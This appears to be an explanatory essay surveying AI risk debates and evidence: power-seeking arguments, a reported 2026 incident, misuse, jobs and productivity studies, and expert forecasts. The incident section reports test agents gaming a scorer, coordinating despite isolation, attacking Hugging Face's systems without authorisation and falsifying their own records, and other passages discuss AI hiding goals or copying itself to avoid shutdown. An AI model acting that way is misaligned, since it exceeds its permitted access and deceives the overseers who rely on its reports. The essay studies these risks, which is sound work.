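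Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that power-seeking is normal. The best-known result, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), measures the power of a position by how well an agent could do from there, on average, across many possible goals. Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on and choose one of three other outcomes. If each goal gives the four outcomes the scores 1 to 4 in a different order, there are 24 possible goals. Shutdown gets the top score under 6 of them, so staying on is better under the other 18. The best score available to the agent averages 3.75 if it stays on and 2.5 if it shuts down. In this sense, staying on is better for most goals because it keeps more options open.

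Thorstad replies that an agent's goals aren't set at random. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and having many other ways to harm her doesn't make him more likely to choose one. He also shows that the counting argument can lead to odd conclusions. Suppose a designer replaces shutdown with a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. With six such states in the example above, one of them is the best outcome in two thirds of the possible orders. By the same reasoning, most agents would then choose something like counting sheep for ever. If that seems absurd, we can't learn much from the original result about how a trained system would treat shutdown.

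This objection to the theorem seems right. An AI system's behavior depends on the goals it gets from training, and counting possible goals is little help in predicting which ones those will be. But the theorem's failure leaves open whether training will produce good goals.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position in between. He finds "at least an element of truth" in instrumental convergence but thinks it may predict little, because it is often impossible to tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. Instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. This is plausible because a little more money or influence may not be worth the effort, but complete control would help with nearly any goal. Doubts about instrumental convergence are therefore less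 reassuring about superintelligence than about current systems.

Thorstad's objection is also a serious problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, who are close to certain of the outcome, but less so for Carlsmith. Carlsmith's argument requires only that some of the systems in use seek power and that their combined efforts disempower humanity, so no single system has to aim at ruling the world. He also gives most of his premises fairly modest probabilities, and showing that a premise is unproven does not show that a probability of 40% is too high.

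### Whether people could step in

Swoboda and colleagues examine several arguments that people might have many opportunities to stop AI systems that sought power. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful, malevolent computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and colleagues (2023) argue that a superintelligence would have a reason to keep people alive because it would depend on them for energy and computer chips. They say this would change only if machines ran the entire economy, which they consider a long way off. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then a senior Google executive, suggested that people would notice the danger and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, though mainly from malicious use.

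Swoboda and colleagues see little hope of averting catastrophe once someone has built a superintelligence. It would by definition be far better than people at planning and persuasion, so it could prepare for a shutdown before anyone attempted one. For example, it might copy itself, or become so important to power grids and banks that switching it off would do great harm.

The reply works if the first seriously dangerous system is already a superintelligence. If AI improves gradually, weaker systems will probably cause trouble first. Carlsmith thinks AI systems might steal money or seize infrastructure, but that people might still contain them and then respond with product recalls, new laws and international agreements. People have shown such restraint before. Accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in some countries, and people have held back from human cloning largely for ethical reasons.

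But Carlsmith also describes how this process could fail. If AI increasingly automates AI research, AI capabilities may grow too fast for people to learn from each failure. Safer systems may cost more or do less, which would put careful developers at a disadvantage. Some systems may hide their goals for years after release because open power-seeking isn't yet worth the risk. People would then correct the failures they could see, while the more dangerous systems remained in use.

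The best time to intervene is before anyone builds a superintelligence, as Pinker suggests. Developers would have to recognise that their next system was dangerous, and then all of them would have to hold back. Swoboda and colleagues doubt they would do either. New abilities often surprise a system's own developers, and no leading company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. OpenAI has since paused some of its training in response to the incidents of 2026, but it is much easier for one company to stop for a few weeks after an embarrassing failure than for every company to stop before anything has gone wrong.

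### What the incidents of 2026 show

In 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta took actions on real systems that they were not authorised to take. The most informative case is from July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 records of what individual agents did, including the reasoning they wrote as they worked.

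OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had a task that a mistake in the test had made impossible, and they looked for a way to pass anyway. They soon worked out how to produce the expected answers but wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the same inquiry, lists some less common reasons, including finding solutions to particular tasks and getting shared infrastructure or login credentials.

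This is good evidence that training can produce unintended goals in advanced systems as well as in simple agents that water tomatoes. OpenAI wanted to know whether the agents could solve security problems, but the agents pursued the score instead. Their behavior also supports a modest form of instrumental convergence. Nobody told them to seek information, access to other computers or help from one another, but they sought all three because these helped them get the score.

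The incident also weakens Thorstad's argument from the moral understanding of language models. According to METR, the agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task.

The evidence on self-preservation is closer to LeCun's view. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, because the others would learn something, and several ended their own runs as a result. That doesn't look like a strong drive to survive. But agents that readily make sacrifices for one another may be harder to control than agents that each look after themselves, and Carlsmith lists better coordination between copies among the advantages AI systems could have over people.

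The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. They succeeded to some extent in about 7% of the records METR examined, though every case METR noticed was a small test. They were trying to fool the automated scorer, and Greenblatt reports that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". But human investigators rely on the same records, so a method developed to fool a scorer could also mislead people.

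None of this shows that the agents wanted power over humanity, or that they would have kept going if the harm to people had been much greater. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done more severe harm in other circumstances, how training produced the behaviour, or whether it was part of a wider pattern. METR also had to rely for much of the analysis on AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. The reasons an agent writes down may also not be the real causes of its behaviour.

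The incident should make people more confident in the claims in Carlsmith's table that safe systems are hard to build and that companies will use unsafe ones by mistake. It provides much less evidence about whether limited damage would lead to the disempowerment of humanity. Hugging Face stopped this attack by cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, but the attack had lasted for days by then, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after that date. No one has tested whether people could stop a much more capable group of agents that was trying to avoid detection.

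### Deliberate misuse

Carlsmith's 5% estimate leaves out catastrophes that people cause on purpose, which don't require a misaligned system. If a user wants to kill a great many people, an AI system that does exactly what the user wants is more dangerous than one that doesn't.

Biological weapons cause the most concern. Swoboda and colleagues explain that AI could help create pathogens worse than any found in nature and could give many more people expert knowledge. They cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers had an AI system meant for discovering medicines propose thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. These molecules were still far from being weapons, because someone would have to make and deliver them. A pathogen could be worse than a chemical weapon because it spreads by itself, though humanity might recover from even a terrible pandemic.

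Misuse could also lead to a lasting dictatorship. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to obey. If AI systems did that work obediently, a small group might take over a country and hold it with very little support from anyone else. Such a regime would be harder to remove if the AI systems were perfectly aligned with its rulers.

Companies describe some of these dangers in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level, the top of its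 scale for cyber risk. The version it released to the public refuses advanced hacking requests.

These are the companies' judgments of their own products, and they measure what a model could contribute to an attack, not how likely an attack is. They also depend on safeguards such as refusals, which don't protect people if an attacker steals the model or gets around its restrictions, or if another developer releases an equally capable model without them.

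One argument against studying extreme AI scenarios is that misuse depends on human malice and carelessness, so it would be better to work on those. Swoboda and colleagues consider this argument for AI risk in general and find it only partly convincing. Better regulation and more careful developers would reduce many of the risks, but knowing which kinds of carelessness matter most requires studying how the worst outcomes could happen. Some measures would also help with both routes to catastrophe. Securing computer systems, for instance, makes them harder for both people and misaligned AI systems to attack.

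## What AI is doing to jobs, productivity and society now

Near-term effects (N in the comparison above) are the part researchers can measure best. Payroll records, job advertisements and logs of programmers' output now cover more than three years of widespread AI use. So far they show no general loss of jobs, but probably fewer openings for young people in some occupations. They also show large productivity gains in some kinds of work, though the gains in what reaches customers are much smaller.

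### Why automation can add jobs and still hurt some workers

Economists often describe a job as a bundle of tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the people who did it lose that part of their work. But the product also becomes cheaper to make, so customers may buy more of it, which makes the people who do the remaining tasks more valuable. Automation can also create new tasks, such as checking the machine's output.

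A hypothetical firm employs 10 junior and 10 senior analysts. Each report it sells takes ten hours of drafting by a junior and ten hours of checking by a senior. AI then takes over eight of the ten drafting hours. If the firm sells as many reports as before, it needs 2 juniors and 10 seniors. If lower prices double its sales, it needs 4 juniors and 20 seniors. It then employs 24 people instead of 20, but 6 fewer juniors. Sales would have to rise fivefold before it needed 10 juniors again.

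The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of freelancers on one online platform after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Writing jobs fell by 2% within four months, and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2%. In another study, demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. Few translators could switch to programming, so the new work probably went mostly to other people.

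Workers report more gains than losses from AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers from the summer of 2026, which has not yet been peer-reviewed. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, 6% had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion. The 3% is about 40 people, and people can often only guess why they lost a job or won a promotion. The survey also can't count jobs that firms decided not to fill, and most of the evidence of harm concerns those jobs.

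### Young people in exposed occupations

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied records from ADP, which runs payroll for many American firms. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could do, and compared employment in June 2026 with that in November 2022.

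Total employment rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

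Firms opened this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also sorted occupations by how people use Anthropic's Claude. Young people's employment had fallen in occupations where Claude mostly does the task itself, but not in those where it mostly helps a person do it. They suggest that AI can more easily replace knowledge learned from books than knowledge gained from experience. The juniors in the invented firm would be at risk for the same reason.

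The evidence is weakest in separating AI's effect from that of education. Young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for how many graduates work in each occupation reduces the difference to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Something other than AI may have hurt graduate jobs. But AI is good at much of what degrees teach, so adjusting for education could also remove part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as early descriptive evidence and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

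Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. A new employee who works from home is harder to supervise and learns less from colleagues, which makes experienced people a safer choice. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tested this with 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025. Taken separately, exposure to AI and suitability for remote work each predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they put both into the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

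The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate because both affect mostly the same occupations. Software developers rank near the top on both measures and electricians near the bottom, and the rank correlation across occupations is 0.77. Lambert and Schindler therefore also looked at firms and regions whose job advertisements had offered remote or hybrid work in 2021 and 2022. These firms and regions later hired relatively fewer juniors than similar ones that had not offered it. Most of the advertisements appeared before ChatGPT, so this is fairly strong evidence that remote work affects junior hiring.

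Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* dates the start of the relative decline in junior hiring to early 2022, several months before ChatGPT came out. AI therefore can't have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it. The article also suggests that remote work and AI could both have contributed, because remote work split office jobs into separate tasks that people handed over digitally, which made the tasks easier for AI to take on later.

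But remote work doesn't seem to explain everything. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for Lambert and Schindler's measure of it, the 18-point difference fell only to 15. The adjustment may matter so much more in Lambert and Schindler's study because the two teams measure different things. Lambert and Schindler look at the junior share of new hires up to 2025, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues look at the number of young people employed up to mid-2026. Lambert and Schindler say their results don't rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market.

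*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the official American household survey to examine unemployment when the class of 2026 left university. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not spike that summer compared with earlier summers, though it would be expected to jump if AI were shutting many graduates out of work altogether. Nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but weren't looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader measure showed no significant increase either. Reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων* gives the summer rate as 7.3%, higher than a year earlier but within the normal range.

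This is compatible with the 19% gap. Of every 100 people aged 22 to 25 in the payroll sample in November 2022, 57 worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. An 11% fall reduces the 57 to about 51, and 10% growth raises the other 43 to about 47, so the total falls only to about 98. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop does not count as unemployed, though she may earn less and learn less for years. The household survey is also much smaller than the payroll sample, so it could miss a modest rise in unemployment.

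Studies from other countries are just as mixed. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports figures that Germany's ifo Institute published on 9 November. Full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in occupations highly exposed to AI had fallen by 14% since the third quarter of 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000, while total employment in the most exposed occupations grew by 1.8%. The institute warns that demographic change and longer periods of education may explain part of this. Infobae also reports that Eurofound, an EU agency, found no disproportionate effect on the young across the 27 member states. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that youth hiring in Canada fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI (from 4% to 3.3%) than in the jobs AI could most easily replace (from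 3.2% to 3%). One would expect the opposite if AI were the main cause.

Layoff figures look more dramatic but are weaker evidence of AI's effect on jobs. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) reports that American employers blamed AI for 208,000 announced job cuts between May 2023 and October 2026. This is little more than 0.1% of American jobs, and employers may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales. The monthly numbers are also erratic. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 such cuts in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. Goldman Sachs estimates that data centres have added 319,000 more construction jobs since 2022 than the wider trend in construction would predict, but some of those jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

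People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026) describes an OECD survey in which employers who used AI were more than three times as likely to have added staff as to have cut them. This may be because growing firms are quicker to adopt AI. Among employers who had made AI-related cuts, nearly half said the cuts hit younger workers harder, while only 9% said they hit older or more experienced workers harder.

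AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in occupations where it can do the work itself. How much is unclear, because remote work and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom had similar effects at about the same time. AI's part may be growing, since the gap in the payroll data was still widening in mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked.

### From faster coding to a more productive economy

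Programming is the best place to look for productivity gains, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record nearly everything they do. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three randomised trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers given an early AI assistant that suggested code as they typed completed 26% more tasks. The standard error is about 10 points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained more. AI can therefore make junior staff more productive even as firms decide they need fewer of them.

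Later tools write whole programs, and their effects are larger. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests, the sets of code changes that programmers submit for approval. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and found that monthly pull requests per active developer slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

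AI probably did not cause all of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with coworkers' output in the same months, and their main estimate is a rise of 1.46 times. Two stricter methods put the gain below 20%, though the researchers think these understate an effect that grows with use. The developers don't seem to have inflated their output by splitting work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

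The extra code meant that each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and the share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68% as automated review took over. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, which is reassuring, but some defects take longer to appear. The company gave its staff unlimited access to AI tools, so most firms should expect smaller gains.

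Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced what happens to the extra code. They matched more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with similar developers from a year earlier. Using all the available kinds of AI tool raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, but raised the number of projects by only 50% and the number of releases (finished versions that users can install) by 30%.

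They explain this by the weak links discussed earlier, and they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and 0.25 is low. To see what it implies, suppose that a stage of production combines code X with human effort H, giving each equal weight:

output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If code (X) and human effort (H) both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output to 1.21, and unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. In this simplified example, most of the possible gain comes from the first doubling, and after that only more or better human effort would help much.

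Even finished software only helps if people use it. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large app marketplaces and found more new apps overall, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. The data also leave out software that companies build for their own use, where AI could be saving money.

Firms are adopting AI quickly, though most still don't use it. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, 3.7% of firms reported using AI in September 2023, according to the research group Employ America, and 22% did in July 2026. IBTimes UK reports that Goldman Sachs put the share at 25% in December. Part of the rise comes from a change in wording, because the Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025 to cover more uses of AI. The survey also counts a firm as a user whether one employee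 has tried AI or everyone depends on it.

In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu used data of this kind to forecast what AI would do to the whole American economy. His *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* multiplies two numbers:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Acemoglu started with an estimate that AI could help with 19.9% of the economy's tasks, weighted by their value. He assumed that using AI would be profitable for 23% of these within ten years, which leaves 4.6%. He then used the average labour saving from early experiments, 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of the affected tasks, so the total saving on each task is about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%, his estimate of the productivity gain over the whole decade. He thought even this might be too high, because the experiments involved tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

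The arithmetic is sound for small changes, but the inputs now look dated. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, and the experiments used AI tools from 2023 or before. If using AI paid off for half of the exposed tasks and saved twice as much labour, the same formula would give about 2.9%. But the results on software suggest that savings on a single task overstate the gains that reach customers. Only two of the ten years have passed, so it is too early to say the forecast was wrong. The formula also leaves out new products and faster science, which account for most of the benefits supporters of AGI expect.

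None of these studies can show what AGI would do, because people still do much of the work in all of them. In the invented firm, employment grew because every extra report needed ten hours of checking by a senior analyst. If AI did the checking and the rest of the drafting too, higher sales would not create more work for analysts. AI that could replace people in this way would also remove the human work that now limits software releases, making explosive growth more plausible. Small effects today are therefore compatible with very large ones later, good or bad, but they don't show that such systems are coming.

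### Pay, power, prejudice, persuasion and electricity

Studies of AI's effect on pay conflict. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had adjusted the number of young people they employed but not their base pay. Lambert and Schindler cite a study of CVs and job advertisements in which starting pay at firms exposed to AI fell by 6.3% for junior posts and 5.9% for mid-level ones. If AI lets a firm produce more without paying its staff more, the gain goes to its customers or its owners, who already tend to be richer than workers.

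Some of the gain also goes to the few companies that sell computing power. In July 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each held 30 to 40% of the British market for cloud computing, which firms use for AI and much else. It concluded that competition was not working well and that customers were probably paying more as a result. A company that wants to train a leading AI model has few other places to rent enough computers, so this market power could grow along with AI.

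Discrimination is easier to measure in software than in people, because a researcher can change one detail and run the program again. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) gave three language models the same CVs under different names and had them rank the candidates. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the tests, and women's names in 11%. These were older models, and employers might not follow such rankings. But one biased model can screen applicants for thousands of employers, so the same person could be rejected repeatedly for the same reason. Human recruiters also discriminate, so whether AI makes hiring less fair overall depends on how it compares with them.

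AI has become very good at changing people's minds. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. An earlier study of nearly 77,000 people in the UK (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) found that the methods that made AI models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This is worrying for elections, though a campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its AI system, whereas people in an experiment have already agreed to.

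AI's ability to persuade can also help people. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 discuss conspiracy theories with more than 2,000 Americans who believed in them. Participants' belief in their chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's total, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025). The agency expected this to more than double to about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, mainly because of AI. These figures cover all data centres, including those that store photos and stream films. A few per cent of world electricity is manageable, but the demand is concentrated in certain regions, where it can strain the grid and raise bills, even for people who don't use AI.

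One of AI's best-tested benefits is in medicine. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI helped radiologists decide which breast scans needed a closer look. Hernström and colleagues (2025) report that this approach found 29% more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists, with 44% fewer readings. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the benefit in lives is smaller than 29% and will take years to measure. The system only reads mammograms, so this benefit doesn't depend on anyone building AGI.

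## How likely experts and forecasters think each outcome is

Carlsmith's calculation is one person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Others have asked similar questions of AI risk specialists, forecasters with good track records, the public and thousands of AI scientists. The answers range from effectively zero to 99%.

### What AI researchers expect

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. It emailed 19,874 people for the latest round, in December 2024. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026, so the answers predate that summer's incidents and much technical progress.

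The survey's respondents gave a median probability of 10% that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A minority gave very high probabilities, which raised the mean to 18.3%. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of researchers in a December 2024 survey answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more.

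Many accounts give the median as 5%, which was the figure in the previous survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites the 2023 results for the same question, a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among 1,321 researchers. The median doubled in about a year, but opinion probably moved less than that suggests. The mean rose by only two points, and because people tend to answer in round numbers, a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

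Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report in the journal version of the 2023 study that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance, depending on how the survey worded the question. For the wording that produced the 51% figure, the median answer was therefore already at least 10% in 2023.

Many AI researchers take both the existential risk and the existential opportunity of AI seriously. In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

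AI Impacts also asked researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which it calls high-level machine intelligence. This goes further than AGI because it includes physical work. Researchers gave it a 50% chance of happening by around 2060 in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, by 2047 in the 2023 survey and by 2042 in the latest one. But in the latest survey, their answer for when people could automate every occupation was 2098. The two answers are hard to reconcile, because a machine that does every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large.

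The same people were more worried about nearer harms. 83% thought AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. Someone could give these answers and still put the risk of disaster at 10%, because people can be more concerned about a harm that is almost certain than about a much worse one that probably won't happen.

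### Present harms and catastrophes on one scale

Asking people how concerned they are about a harm doesn't separate how likely they think it is from how bad they think it would be. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study of 24 risks, held in three rounds from September to November 2025. Participants in a Delphi study answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds.

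For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points of probability among five levels of harm it could cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. They did this once assuming that companies and governments take no further AI-specific precautions, and again assuming that they take practical, cost-effective ones. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for some of the risks.

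| Risk | No further precautions | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or hacking | 21.5% | 12% |
| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Inequality and unemployment | over 10% | 11% |
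| Environmental harm | over 10% | 12% |

On average, the experts rated the leading risks about equally severe. Dangerous capabilities, competition, and weapons and cyberattacks each scored 3.49 out of 5, concentration of power scored 3.47, and false information scored 3.44. The 95% confidence intervals for the probabilities also overlap, at 12% to 25% for concentration of power and 17% to 26% for dangerous capabilities, so it isn't clear which of the two the experts considered more likely to cause a catastrophe.

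The experts in the study thought a catastrophe from concentrated power was about as likely as one from misaligned AI, so the study doesn't support a simple division between speculative catastrophes and real present harms. They expected precautions to reduce the risk from misalignment much more, to 9%, while the risk from inequality and unemployment stayed at 11%. One participant explained that inequality is deeply entrenched in economic and social systems. But Saeri and colleagues warn that some risks may have fallen further partly because they started higher.

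The comparison's main weakness is its definition of a catastrophe. A loss of $100 billion is about a third of one per cent of annual US output, so a modest rise in unemployment could cause it. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, a common figure in American policy, a million deaths is a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times as large. Two risks with the same probability in the table could therefore differ greatly in expected harm. Both thresholds are also far below human extinction, so none of these figures is an estimate of existential risk.

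The experts in the study gave at least a 10% chance to each of 18 risks. News reports have sometimes reduced this to a single number. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, for example, describes the study as finding a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. If the 18 risks were independent and each exactly 10% likely, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). They are surely not independent, since one cyberattack could count towards several of the risks, and the study did not ask for a combined figure. But the combined chance can't be lower than that of the most likely single risk, which is 21.5%.

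These estimates may also be too high. Some of the experts volunteered through a public form, and people who volunteer for a study of AI risk are probably more worried than those who don't. Each expert also rated the risks in their own specialty, which they may consider especially important. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to choose their three main concerns from the 24 risks, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of lists.

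### When AGI might arrive

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions. Its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, defines AGI as a system that does better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

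Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts thought 80% likely. If it does, there is a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40% (80% of 50%). These experts would therefore give AGI an even chance only by some date after 2050.

The panel was forecasting whether most of its members will agree that AGI exists, which is slightly different from forecasting AGI itself. This lets the question be settled but makes the answers easy to misread. A comment on *Introducing LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes how the institute reworded an earlier result after criticism. The average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. This is different from a 23% chance of rapid progress, because someone sure that progress will be slow might still expect a quarter of the panel to disagree.

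The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, expects much faster change. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the group's November 2026 forecast, which gives the 2027 date for an intelligence explosion mentioned earlier. The forecasts differ partly because the two groups are predicting different events. An intelligence explosion could begin once AI is very good at AI research, even if it is still bad at other work, such as law. But if an explosion did begin in 2027, AGI would hardly take another 23 years, so the two groups must also disagree about how fast AI will improve. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, before the summer's incidents and the release of GPT-6 Astra, which may have changed some panelists' views.

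With a weaker definition, AGI looks much closer. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on an online survey of 103 AI researchers that the publication Cybernews ran in October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. Yet 52% thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must believe that a breakthrough is needed and that AGI is at most five years away or already here. The sample is small, so these shares are rough.

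### Why experts disagree

Individual estimates differ even more than the averages. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", though International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him as saying that "nobody knows how to estimate it". *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) notes that Evan Hubinger, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance above 10% the same month. The two estimates came days apart, so one may have influenced the other. Dario Amodei in September 2025 gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes much less severe than extinction.

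Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. To find out why experts disagree, Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about two thirds of them academics.

Their answers fell into two broad groups. One group saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe, and many wanted AGI soon. The other group saw advanced AI as an agent that people might fail to control. They expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself and wanted more caution.

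Safety researchers and academics disagreed especially sharply about whether people can always turn AI off. This is the same dispute as the one over instrumental convergence. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers gave the claim that people always can an average of 1.3, while academics gave it 2.9.

The groups still agreed on some things. About 77% of all participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people overstate those risks, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible because someone can think that a 50% estimate of the chance of catastrophe is far too high and still find a 2% chance alarming.

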